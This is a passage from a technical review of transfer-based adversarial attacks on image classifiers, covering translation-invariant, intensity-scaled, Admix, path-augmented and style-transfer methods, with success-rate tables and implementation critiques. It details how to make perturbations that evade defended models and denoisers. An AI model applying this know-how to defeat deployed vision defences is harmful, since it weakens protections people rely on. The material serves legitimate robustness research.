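Any of the kernels works much better than none. The uniform kernel is the worst of them throughout, which Dong and colleagues take as support for giving large shifts less weight. They may be right, but the kernels also differ in how far they blur. At a length of 15, the standard deviation along one axis is about 4.3 pixels for the uniform kernel, 3.2 for the linear one and 2.3 for the Gaussian (with σ = k/3), so the uniform kernel may just blur too much. A fairer test of shape would compare kernels with the same standard deviation. Dong and colleagues adopted the Gaussian kernel, although the linear one is as good or better in two of the three columns.

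They also varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 21. Success against five of the defended targets rose at first and levelled off beyond 15×15, which became the standard setting. If σ is k/3, the blur keeps widening as the kernel gets longer, so near-zero weights at the edges don't fully explain the levelling-off.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which trains a neural network to produce the perturbation in one pass, uses a much narrower kernel. Its Gaussian smoothing works best against adversarially trained models with a kernel of size 3, and the adversarial images start to lose their effect as the kernel grows. This attack smooths the perturbation itself, whereas TI smooths the gradient and then takes its sign, so every pixel still moves by a full step however much the blur shrinks the gradient. That difference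 could explain why TI works with a kernel five times as long, though none of these comparisons isolates it. A later generator-based attack, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021), also smooths its images during training, but with an adaptive Gaussian kernel instead of a fixed one.

For normally trained targets, Dong and colleagues switched to a 7×7 kernel, reasoning that such models rely on similar parts of the image, so perturbations need less smoothing to transfer between them. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the smaller kernel raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 47.1% to 52.4% on Inception-v4 and from 50.3% to 63.4% on VGG-16. A kernel that works well on one kind of target may work poorly on another, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence can't choose the right one in advance.

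### Results from a single surrogate

The next table breaks down the results for the 15×15 Gaussian kernel, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Target | FGSM | FGSM with TI | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 15.6% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 14.7% | 28.9% | 17.4% | 35.1% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 7.0% | 22.3% | 9.5% | 25.8% |
| HGD | 2.1% | 18.4% | 6.9% | 25.7% |
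| Random resizing and padding | 6.5% | 19.8% | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| JPEG compression | 19.9% | 25.5% | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| TVM | 18.8% | 30.7% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| Third-placed entry | 9.8% | 24.5% | 12.9% | 26.7% |

The HGD row is the most striking. Plain FGSM has almost no effect on HGD, which misclassifies 2.1% of the images under this attack. With no attack, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, measured an error rate of 1.7% on the 1,000 development images from the same competition. Smoothed FGSM fools HGD on nearly a fifth of the images. It also beats ordinary MI-FGSM in every row, with one gradient evaluation instead of ten.

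Perturbation size can't account for the FGSM results, because FGSM uses practically the whole budget with or without the kernel. It could contribute to the gains of the iterative attacks, since a steadier gradient could push more pixels to the limit. Dong and colleagues also ran the attacks with a cap on the overall Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of on each pixel. Smoothing still helped MI-FGSM from Inception-v3, but the average success rate over the eight targets rose only from 11.4% to 17.9%, compared with 14.5% to 29.5% under the per-pixel cap. The two caps allow different amounts of change, so the smaller gain could have several causes.

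Other surrogates gave similar or larger gains. With Inception-ResNet-v2, TI raised MI-FGSM's success rate on IncRes-v2ens from 19.7% to 49.3%, although this target shares the surrogate's architecture, which presumably makes transfer easier. When Dong and colleagues attacked four normally trained surrogates at once and added DI, the average success rate over the eight targets was 82%.

### Image regions or low frequencies

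Dong and colleagues explain these gains by differences in the image regions that models rely on. They drew class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the predicted class, for three normally trained models and four defended ones. The normally trained models had similar maps, and the defended models' maps differed from these. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the defended models being trained on different data or transforming the image before classifying it. On their account, an ordinary attack makes the perturbation depend too much on the regions the surrogate relies on. Optimising over shifted images reduces this dependence, so the perturbation is more likely to fool a model that relies on other regions.

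The maps are suggestive, but they are only a few examples. Nobody measured whether transfer fails more often where the maps disagree more, or whether TI helps most in those cases. A 15×15 kernel also shifts the gradient by at most 7 pixels, about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image, while the regions in such maps typically span a large part of an object. Such a small shift seems unlikely to help the attack reach a different region. And a sign-based attack already changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, including those the surrogate mostly ignores.

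The competing explanation is that TI works because defended models are weak against coarse perturbations, which would make the translation argument incidental. Convolution with any of these kernels is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes across the image and removes rapid ones. The kernel (¼, ½, ¼) turns the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1, …) into zeros, except at the ends, and leaves a constant row unchanged. With the 15×15 Gaussian with σ = k/3, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep about 66% of their strength, those that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 19%, and those that repeat every 4 pixels almost vanish. Taking the sign afterwards restores some sharp edges between the coarse patches, but most of the fine detail is still lost.

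About six months before TI, Sharma, Le and Alzantot had already smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter, without the translation argument, in the attack that won the targeted track of the CAAD 2018 competition. They saw the smoothing as regularisation that keeps the perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely. Their development tests ran ten steps of targeted MI-FGSM on several surrogates with a budget of 32. Smoothing raised the targeted success rate from 0.12% to 29.6% on NASNet, a normally trained network outside the ensemble. Against HGD the rate rose from 0% to 62.9%, but HGD contains classifiers that were among the surrogates. Sharma and colleagues called the effect unreasonably strong and said that nobody understood it well.

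Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, then tested the frequency explanation directly. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, to restrict MI-FGSM's perturbation to some of these patterns. One version kept only the lowest frequencies, and others kept the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen ones. At a typical setting, each version kept about 18% of the frequencies. If a smaller search space were enough to prevent overfitting, all the versions should have helped about equally.

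The low-frequency version beat the other three in every setting, and it was the only one to improve clearly on the unrestricted attack against defended targets. These targets were IncRes-v2ens alone and behind the preprocessing steps of the four best defences from the 2017 competition. The preprocessing added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, and HGD's denoiser added none in the test where the attacker had the gradients of the classifier behind it. Replacing the cosine transform with a 7×7 Gaussian filter gave the same pattern of results. Since that is close to what TI does, it makes the HGD row in the table above much easier to explain. MI-FGSM with TI also does about equally well against IncRes-v2ens and HGD (25.8% and 25.7%), though the two targets may not share a classifier.

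*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) similarly proposes that low-frequency perturbations can get past denoisers because denoising leaves low frequencies mostly unchanged. Its experiments involve attackers who can query the target, so they support the general idea more than any claim about transfer.

Sharma and colleagues found no gain from low-frequency perturbations in transfer between normally trained models. They concluded that defensive training reduces a model's weaknesses mainly at higher frequencies and leaves it about as vulnerable as before at low ones. The first result fits Dong and colleagues' small gains on Inception-v4, but not their 13-point gain on VGG-16. Sharma and colleagues tested only one normally trained target, NASNet, so their result may not generalise. Resizing might explain the gain on VGG-16, though this is only a guess. VGG-16 normally takes 224-pixel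 images, and shrinking a 299-pixel image to fit would remove fine detail and favour a smoother perturbation.

The frequency experiment doesn't rule out the explanation based on image regions, because it never measures them. Both explanations also predict large gains on defended targets and small ones elsewhere. A sharper test would be to compute all 225 gradients at the shifted images, average them with the Gaussian weights, and compare the resulting attack with the one that convolves a single gradient. If robustness to shifts explains the gains, averaging the gradients from real shifts should work at least as well as the convolution.

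DI allows a rough version of this comparison, since its random padding moves the picture by up to about 30 pixels. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DI raised MI-FGSM's success rate against HGD from 6.9% to 9.7%, while TI raised it to 25.7%. The comparison isn't well controlled, because DI also resizes the image and tries only one position per step. Still, if shifts were the reason TI works, DI's real shifts would probably have helped more. Together with the problem in the derivation, this makes the low-pass explanation the more likely one, at least for defended targets.

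If that is right, TI should help less on images with few frequencies. Sharma and colleagues tested the low-frequency restriction on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels, against an adversarially trained model. When the surrogate was also adversarially trained, the success rate fell steadily from 38.1% with no restriction to 20.0% with only the lowest 4×4 block of frequencies.

Coarse perturbations are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues judged their low-frequency perturbations perceptible at a budget of 16, though people would still identify the picture's content the same way. Perturbations under the same per-pixel limit can therefore differ in visibility, and part of TI's advantage at a fixed ε may come from making more noticeable changes.

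## Averaging over intensity-scaled copies (SI)

In the scale-invariant method (SI), "scale" refers to pixel intensity, not image size. The attack multiplies every pixel value by a number such as ½. Other attacks, including *S4ST* (2024), use "scaling" to mean resizing the image.

Lin and colleagues proposed SI together with a new optimiser step, a combination called SI-NI-FGSM. The analogy with training suggests using more surrogates, so they looked for a way to get several from one network.

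### Several models from one network

Their idea rests on two definitions. A transformation T is *loss-preserving* if it leaves the loss about the same for every input x with correct label y:

$$J(f(T(x)), y) \approx J(f(x), y)$$

Given such a T, the attacker can treat f′(x) = f(T(x)) as a new model. Lin and colleagues call this *model augmentation*. The new model needs no training, and it is a sensible target because it classifies about as well as the old one.

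The first layer of a convolutional network computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the offsets. Halving the intensity of the input x has the same effect as halving W, so f(x/2) is the original network with its first-layer weights halved and every other parameter unchanged. Models this closely related presumably share most of their quirks, so averaging over five of them should help less than averaging over five separately trained networks.

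To show that intensity scaling preserves the loss, Lin and colleagues multiplied images by a range of factors and measured the average loss on Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101. The average loss stayed stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3. Like TI's check on shifted images, this average is weaker evidence than the definition requires.

The definition is also incomplete because it covers only the loss. The attack needs a transformation that changes the gradient while keeping the loss roughly constant. The identity transformation, T(x) = x, preserves the loss perfectly but is useless because it gives the same gradient again. The loss measurements don't show whether intensity scaling changes the gradient.

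### The algorithm

SI maximises the average loss over m copies, each half as intense as the one before, under the usual budget:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J(f(S_i(x^{adv})), y), \qquad S_i(x) = \frac{x}{2^i}$$

Lin and colleagues use m = 5, which gives the copies x, x/2, x/4, x/8 and x/16. At each step, the attack averages the surrogate's gradients on these five copies and uses the average in place of the single gradient in the MI-FGSM update.

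SI uses the same five scaling factors at every step, whereas DI draws a new random transformation each time. The last copy is scaled by 0.0625, below the range in which Lin and colleagues found the loss to be stable.

### Darker or greyer

The appearance of x/2 depends on how the code stores pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, zero is black and halving darkens the picture. If they run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, so halving pulls every value towards mid-grey and lowers the contrast. The table converts both cases to the usual 0 to 255 scale.

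| Copy | Range if stored in [0, 1] | Range if stored in [−1, 1] | Chain-rule factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0–255 | 0–255 | 1 |
| x/2 | 0–128 | 64–191 | 1/2 |
| x/4 | 0–64 | 96–159 | 1/4 |
| x/8 | 0–32 | 112–143 | 1/8 |
| x/16 | 0–16 | 120–135 | 1/16 |

Both versions reduce the contrast by the same amount, and the perturbation shrinks with it, from 16 to 1 in the last copy. Only the [0, 1] version also changes the overall brightness. Lin and colleagues attacked TensorFlow Inception networks that take values from −1 to 1, so the original attack probably made greyer copies. The PyTorch implementations in Torchattacks and the ARES library expect images in [0, 1] and make darker copies. A success rate measured with one version may not hold for the other.

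### The factor from the chain rule

The last column of the table comes from differentiating the loss on each copy with respect to the unscaled image:

$$\nabla_x J(f(x/2^i), y) = \frac{1}{2^i}\, \nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = x/2^i}$$

If the gradients at the five copies were equally large, the unscaled image would supply 52% of the sum and the faintest copy 3%. But if halving an image never changed its loss, differentiating J(f(x/2), y) = J(f(x), y) shows that the gradient at the halved copy would be exactly twice the gradient at the original. The factor of ½ would cancel this, so every copy would contribute equally and the average would be the plain gradient. SI, like TI, can therefore help only to the extent that the invariance it is named after fails.

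Public code disagrees about the factor. Torchattacks differentiates with respect to the unscaled image and keeps it. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.si_ni_fgsm*, the ARES version, differentiates with respect to each copy and adds up the results, which drops it. Take a pixel whose gradients at the five copies are 4, −2, −3, −1 and −2:

| | x | x/2 | x/4 | x/8 | x/16 | Average | Pixel moves |
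|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor kept | 4 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.4 | up |
| Factor dropped | 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −0.8 | down |

Keeping the factor is correct if the aim is to maximise the average loss. Dropping it maximises a weighted average in which copy i has weight 2^i. That isn't necessarily a worse attack, because the faint copies are the ones that add something to the plain gradient.

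A more important ARES setting is the number of copies. It defaults to 1, so unless the user changes it, ARES's "SI-NI-FGSM" processes only the unscaled image.

### SI without the Nesterov step

The "NI" in SI-NI-FGSM stands for Nesterov iteration, after an optimisation method that evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current position. Lin and colleagues move the image along the accumulated gradient first and compute the new gradient there:

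$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t$$

The rest of the update is the same as in MI-FGSM. The step needs no extra gradient evaluations and is meant to correct the update direction before the momentum overshoots. The full attack makes its five copies from x^nes.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding SI to the Nesterov attack had a large effect on normally trained and defended targets alike:

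| Attack | Gradient evaluations per step | Inception-v4 | Inc-v3ens3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 52.6% | 12.9% |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 5 | 76.0% | 31.6% |

Both rows include the Nesterov step, so the gains of 23.4 and 18.7 points come from SI and its extra computation. This effect is broader than that of DI or TI. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, DI raised the success rate of MI-FGSM by 27 points on Inception-v4 but by only 5 on Inc-v3ens3. TI showed the opposite pattern in Dong and colleagues' tests, where the success rate rose from 47.1% to 52.4% on Inception-v4 and from 20.5% to 35.8% on Inc-v3ens3. The image sets differ, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. However, DI and TI need only one gradient evaluation per step, so this comparison doesn't establish how SI ranks when all three use equal computation.

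The Nesterov step itself probably adds only a few percentage points. NI-FGSM reaches 52.6% on Inception-v4, and the original momentum paper reports 48.8% for MI-FGSM, although on different images.

The look-ahead's effect also depends on how the gradient is normalised. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. A 299×299 colour image has 268,203 entries, so the entries of the accumulated gradient g are tiny. With ten steps of size 1.6, the look-ahead moves a pixel by at most about 0.00005 brightness levels on average, which is negligible. Torchattacks divides by the mean instead, so its look-ahead moves a pixel by α on average after the first iteration, and can move it further in later ones. The choice makes no difference to MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of g. ARES divides by the sum and uses one copy by default, so its default SI-NI-FGSM is practically the same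 as MI-FGSM.

SI also works without Nesterov momentum. In *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023) added DI, TI and SI separately to MI-FGSM and tested them on the 1,000 images that Lin and colleagues supplied. They used each of six pretrained networks in turn as the surrogate. For three of these surrogates, the table gives the average success rate over the other five networks.

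| Surrogate | DI | TI (7×7 kernel) | SI (five copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 41.0% | 43.0% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.5% | 57.5% | 83.3% |
| VGG-16 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 78.2% |

SI leads by at least 20 points in every row, again with five times the gradient evaluations. The table has no row for MI-FGSM alone, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much each one adds. Some baselines also look low. TI scores 36.4% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 here, compared with 52.4% for the same combination in Dong and colleagues' paper.

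Later attacks mostly use SI as a component. Lin and colleagues combined it with DI and TI as SI-NI-TI-DIM. Admix mixes other images into the copies and reduces to SI when the mixed-in share is zero.

### Other sets of factors

Powers of two are a convenient choice, but Lin and colleagues' loss measurements give no reason to prefer them to other scale factors. Wang, Ying and colleagues varied the number of copies with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and found that SI's success rate starts to fall beyond about five copies. They attribute the drop to the faintest copies. Their pixel values lie in [0, 1], so the brightest possible pixel in a sixth copy, x/32, is about 8 out of 255, and the image is nearly black.

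Their alternative spaces the factors evenly between a lower limit L and an upper limit H:

$$U_i(x) = \left(L + i\,\frac{H-L}{m-1}\right) x, \qquad i = 0, \dots, m-1$$

With L = 0.1, H = 0.75 and five copies, the evenly spaced factors are 0.1, 0.26, 0.43, 0.59 and 0.75. Even spacing did about as well as SI with up to five copies, and beyond five it kept improving while SI declined. The exact factors therefore hardly matter for the standard attack, and even spacing helps only if the attacker has enough compute for more copies.

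The experiments on the limits are more informative about loss preservation. Among lower limits from 0 to 0.3, the best was 0.1, which is also where Lin and colleagues' stable range begins. This suggests that copies outside the range hurt transfer. Upper limits between 0.5 and 1 gave nearly the same results, except that H = 1 did worse than the rest. A factor of 1 leaves the image unscaled and preserves the loss exactly, yet including it lowered transfer. Wang, Ying and colleagues suspect overfitting, since this copy brings back the surrogate's ordinary gradient.

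If they are right, standard SI is oddly designed, because it always includes the unscaled image and, when the code keeps the chain-rule factor, gives that copy's gradient the largest weight. But the comparison may be flawed. The pseudocode for the evenly spaced version takes the gradient with respect to each transformed copy, which drops the factor, while the paper's formula for SI keeps it. If the experiments followed the two formulas, part of the difference beyond five copies could come from the weighting rather than the spacing.

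### Why networks tolerate the change

Lin and colleagues say it is unclear why the loss is stable, but suggest that batch normalisation may be the reason. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from the values passing through the network and divides them by a standard deviation, which might dampen a change in intensity.

During training, the layer computes both numbers from the current batch of images. When the trained network classifies an image, it normally uses fixed values stored from training. The layer then multiplies by and adds the same constants for every input, so it doesn't adjust for an image that is dimmer than usual. Despite its name, batch normalisation therefore doesn't cancel the scaling, though it could still matter indirectly by influencing what the network learns.

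A network can also keep the right label when its loss changes. If it has only convolutions without offsets, max-pooling and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, halving the input halves every class score and leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. The loss still changes, because smaller gaps between the scores mean lower confidence. With two classes and a gap of 8 in favour of the correct one, the cross-entropy is 0.0003. Scaling the input from x to x/16 reduces the gap to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. Real networks have offsets, so this is only a limiting case.

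All four networks in Lin and colleagues' loss measurements contain batch normalisation, so the measurements can't test the suggestion. The VGG-16 row above is a better test, since the original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation. SI leads DI by 31 points with VGG-16 and by 30 with ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation. If SI worked because of batch normalisation, its lead should be much smaller with VGG-16. But VGG networks also exist in versions with batch normalisation, and Wang, Ying and colleagues don't specify which version they used. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) tested transfer between both kinds of VGG network and found that these layers affect how well perturbations transfer. Raw success rates from VGG-16 would therefore be hard to interpret even if the version were known, and SI's lead over DI is the better guide.

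Training data may be the simpler explanation. *S4ST* attributes a network's tolerance of resizing to the variety of sizes in natural images and to augmentation during training, not to the architecture. Photographs also vary in exposure and contrast, and many training pipelines vary both on purpose. This would easily explain a stable loss when intensity is scaled by ½ or 1.3, but it's less convincing at 0.1, because few training images are that dim. Measuring the loss curves of networks trained with and without batch normalisation, and with and without brightness augmentation, would separate the two explanations.

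## Mixing in other images (Admix and its successors)

DI, TI and SI all transform a single image. An untargeted attack tries to move that image into some other class, so *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) mixes in images from other classes. It builds on SI by adding a faint version of another image to the adversarial image before making the intensity-scaled copies.

### Mixup as an attack

The idea comes from mixup, a method of augmenting training data. Mixup blends two training images x and x′, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

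$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'$$

If x is a dog, x′ is a bus and λ is 0.7, the network learns to label the mixture 70% dog and 30% bus. Training on such mixtures often helps networks generalise, so by analogy, mixing in other images might help attacks transfer.

Replacing the plain gradient in MI-FGSM with a mixup gradient barely improves transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 43.6% to 44.2% on Inception-v4 and from 13.1% to 13.5% on Inc-v3ens3, but fell from 100% to 71.8% on the surrogate itself.

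The mixed label is one likely reason. With cross-entropy, the loss on a mixed image splits into two terms:

$$J(f(\tilde x), \tilde y) = \lambda\, J(f(\tilde x), y) + (1-\lambda)\, J(f(\tilde x), y')$$

Maximising the second term lowers the surrogate's confidence in "bus", although misclassifying the dog as a bus would count as a success for the attacker. Wang, He and colleagues also suspected that the other image influences the gradient too much in mixup. They tested the two suspicions separately. Keeping the original label improved on mixup, but keeping the mixed label and making the original image dominant improved on it more. Admix makes both changes and did best.

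### The Admix gradient

At each step, the attacker draws m₂ images x′₁, x′₂, … from other classes, adds each one to the current adversarial image with strength η, and makes m₁ copies of each sum at SI's intensities. If u_ij is copy i of the sum with image j, the attack averages the gradients over all the copies:

$$u_{ij} = 2^{-i}\,\big(x^{adv}_t + \eta\, x'_j\big), \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{m_1 m_2}\sum_{i,\,j} 2^{-i}\, \nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=u_{ij}} \qquad (0 \le i < m_1,\; 1 \le j \le m_2)$$

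The defaults are m₁ = 5, m₂ = 3 and η = 0.2, so each step takes 15 gradient evaluations and a ten-step attack takes 150. When η = 0, no other images are mixed in, so each of the three groups consists of the same five copies that SI uses, and the average gradient equals SI's.

In the notation T(x) = Ax + b, the added image appears only in b. It changes the point at which the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, but it does not appear in the Jacobian of T or in the image the attacker submits.

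Take a pixel with the value 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the three added images have 0.90, 0.10 and 0.40 at the same position. The surrogate then processes these 15 values:

| Added pixel | Sum | Sum/2 | Sum/4 | Sum/8 | Sum/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.043 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.036 |

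Suppose the surrogate's gradients for the five copies in the top row are 2, −4, −4, 0 and 8. The chain rule multiplies them by 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 to give 2, −2, −1, 0 and 0.5, which sum to −0.5. If the other rows sum to 2 and −1, the total is 0.5 and the average is 0.5/15, or about 0.03. If there is no momentum from earlier steps, this positive average raises the pixel by one step of 1.6 brightness levels, from 0.500 to 0.506. The next step starts from 0.506 with three new images.

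On this scale an added image can change a pixel by up to 51 of 255 levels, more than three times the perturbation budget.

### Results and ablations

Wang, He and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet images that Lin and colleagues supplied. They built every method into MI-FGSM and ran it for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16. The surrogate in the table is Inception-v3.

| Target | DI | TI (7×7 kernel) | SI | Admix |
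|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 64.3% | 48.8% | 69.4% | 82.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 60.9% | 43.6% | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 53.2% | 39.5% | 62.7% | 75.2% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 19.9% | 24.8% | 32.5% | 39.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 18.3% | 21.3% | 30.7% | 39.2% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 9.3% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| *Gradient evaluations per step* | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

Admix beats SI by about 13 points on the normally trained targets and by 2 to 9 on the defended ones, with three times the computation. When Wang, He and colleagues varied the number of added images, success rose on every target up to three images. An attack with one added image needs only five gradient evaluations, as many as SI, so part of the gain seems to require no extra computation. Beyond three images, success tended to fall on normally trained targets but kept rising on adversarially trained ones.

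Success also varied with the mixing strength η, rising quickly from η = 0 and peaking at 0.2 on the adversarially trained targets. For Admix combined with TI and DI, the peak was at 0.2 or 0.25 on all targets.

Other groups mostly confirm Admix's lead over SI, but its size varies a lot. In the tests by Wang, Ying and colleagues, Admix averaged 80.0% over five normally trained targets with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 13 points above SI, and 91.2% with ResNet-50, 8 points above SI. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same Admix settings on the 2017 competition images and found a much smaller difference. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, Admix and SI were level, at 72.7% and 73.1% on average. With three surrogates at once, SI was slightly ahead, at 79.8% against 78.8%. In the original paper,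 Admix led SI by 7 to 8 points on defended targets with four surrogates. It isn't clear why the results differ.

Wang, Ying and colleagues also object to adding the images, arguing that the added image can outweigh the original in dark regions and that addition can only make pixels brighter. Both points are right for pixel values from 0 to 1, although at η = 0.2 the added image can outweigh only pixels darker than 51 on the 0–255 scale. If the values run from −1 to 1, dark regions of the added image are negative and make the sum darker.

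The alternative turns the other image into a mask, M = (1 − r) + 2r·x′, and multiplies the original by it. With r = 0.5, the mask multiplies each pixel by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. With 15 gradient evaluations per step and SI's intensities, adversarial examples made by multiplying transferred much better to all five targets than those made by adding.

### Does the other class matter?

Wang, He and colleagues hypothesize that Admix works because adding a picture from another class moves the copy closer to the decision boundary, where the gradient may give a more accurate direction. To test this, they replaced the addition with CutMix, which pastes a patch of another image over part of the original and doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the boundary. CutMix transferred better than SI to normally trained targets, worse than SI to adversarially trained ones, and much worse than Admix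 to both.

The conclusion that information from other classes doesn't always help is fair. The support for the boundary hypothesis is weaker, because the test didn't measure distances to the boundary. CutMix also hides part of the original image, and the hidden pixels get no gradient from that copy, which could explain its poor results just as well.

Xiaosen Wang, the first author of the Admix paper, later developed the hypothesis with Yin. In *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, Wang and Yin (2023) propose that adversarial images transfer best where the boundaries between several wrong classes meet. They illustrate this with two linear classifiers and three classes of points in a plane. MI-FGSM moves a point across the nearest boundary, while Admix without intensity scaling moves it towards where the other two classes meet.

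The gradient of a linear classifier shows why this happens. If the score of class k is w_k·x and its predicted probability is p_k, then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

Each term pushes the image towards one wrong class, with a strength equal to that class's current probability. For a dog that looks a little like a wolf, the wolf term dominates, and the attack fails if the target model has its boundary between dogs and wolves in a different place. Mixing in a picture of a bus raises the probability of "bus", so the averaged gradient also pushes towards buses and depends less on one boundary. The formula implies that any change that spreads the surrogate's probability over several wrong classes would have a similar effect, even without a second image.

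Wang and Yin concluded that Admix adds too little of the other image. Their attack, MIST, mixes the two images with λ between 0.2 and 0.8, shifts one of them at random and keeps the original label. Its average success rate on eight normally trained networks was 87.9%, compared with 69.7% for Admix. MIST uses 30 mixed images per step, twice as many as Admix, though two attacked images can share each forward pass. Its gradient is essentially that of mixup with the original label, which did worse than Admix in the 2021 tests. MIST may be able to use a larger share of the other image because it averages over more mixtures.

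### Plain colours

If other classes were essential, mixing in a plain colour should work much less well. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method*, provide something close to this control, although they had a different aim. They start from the fact that SI already blends the image with a plain colour:

$$\frac{x}{2^i} = \frac{1}{2^i}\,x + \Big(1-\frac{1}{2^i}\Big)\cdot 0$$

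The version of SI that makes greyer copies places them on a straight path from the image to a grey square. Admix follows a path from the mixed image to the same grey square. Zhang, Huang and colleagues criticise this approach for using only one path and for continuing it so close to grey that the object disappears.

The path-augmented method (PAM) blends the image along paths towards eight colours, with four copies on each path. The eight were chosen from 27 candidates (every combination of −1, 0 and 1 in the three colour channels) by measuring how well each path transferred on 1,000 separate images. A small network, the semantics predictor, limits how far each path goes. PAM uses 32 gradient evaluations per step, but 25 would be enough because the first copy on every path is the same unmixed image.

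The table gives success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. "Colours only" is PAM without the predictor.

| Target | SI | Admix | Colours only | PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 67.7% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 31.4% | 34.8% | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 17.5% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

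Plain colours work better than photographs of other classes on all four targets. The predictor adds only one to three points, and its published formula can't be quite right. It multiplies the colour by the predictor's output, so the predictor should have no effect on SI's path, where the colour is zero, yet the paper reports that it improves SI by about a point.

The comparison somewhat favours PAM. Choosing its colours by how well the attacks transfer requires access to networks other than the surrogate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also gave SI 32 copies to match PAM's computation, but if these follow SI's formula, 24 of them have a contrast of less than one brightness level and add practically nothing.

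Unlike Admix, PAM adds no objects from other classes, but it performs almost as well in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PAM averages 55.8% and Admix 56.6% over 13 models, including the surrogate. PAM is slightly ahead on the other convolutional networks and about five points behind on vision transformers.

### Mixing an image with itself

Ge and colleagues take the opposite approach to Admix and mix the image with an altered version of itself. They argue that resizing, scaling and similar changes leave the image in the same visual domain, which limits how different the copies can be. Their style transfer method (STM) uses a neural network to give the image a random artistic style, with new textures, colours and contrast but the same objects. It then blends this version, x_s, with the original and adds random noise r:

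$$\bar x = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)\,x_s + r$$

The defaults are γ = 0.5, noise of up to 32 brightness levels and 20 copies per step. The algorithm takes the gradient with respect to the blended image and doesn't backpropagate through the style network, so in effect it treats the stylised picture as a fixed addition, as Admix treats a photograph.

Styling alone makes the picture hard to recognise. Inception-v3 correctly classified 95.1% of the original images but only 38.2% of the stylised ones. Ge and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the style network until four classifiers recognised its output more often, which raised the figure to 61.0%. Blending with the original raised it to 88.2%. Transfer from Inception-v3 improved at the same stages:

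| Copies, all with noise | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inc-v3ens3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 49.7% | 47.1% | 22.3% |
| Stylised | 57.8% | 55.3% | 36.5% |
| Stylised, network fine-tuned | 71.9% | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Stylised and blended with the original (STM) | 90.8% | 90.1% | 68.3% |

In the same tests, Admix reached 78.6%, 75.1% and 40.9% on these targets with 15 gradient evaluations per step instead of 20. STM also leads Admix in the 2026 benchmark, 73.0% to 56.6%.

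One of the four classifiers used for fine-tuning, Inception-v4, is also a target. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results much, because fine-tuning helped about as much on Inception-ResNet-v2, which wasn't among the four. But the attacker needs several pretrained classifiers, so STM isn't strictly an attack from a single surrogate.

STM is strong evidence that mixing can improve an attack without images from other classes. STM and the results for plain colours together make it unlikely that information from other classes is the main reason Admix works. Photographs may still be a convenient source of variation, since Admix needs no style network or ranking of colours.

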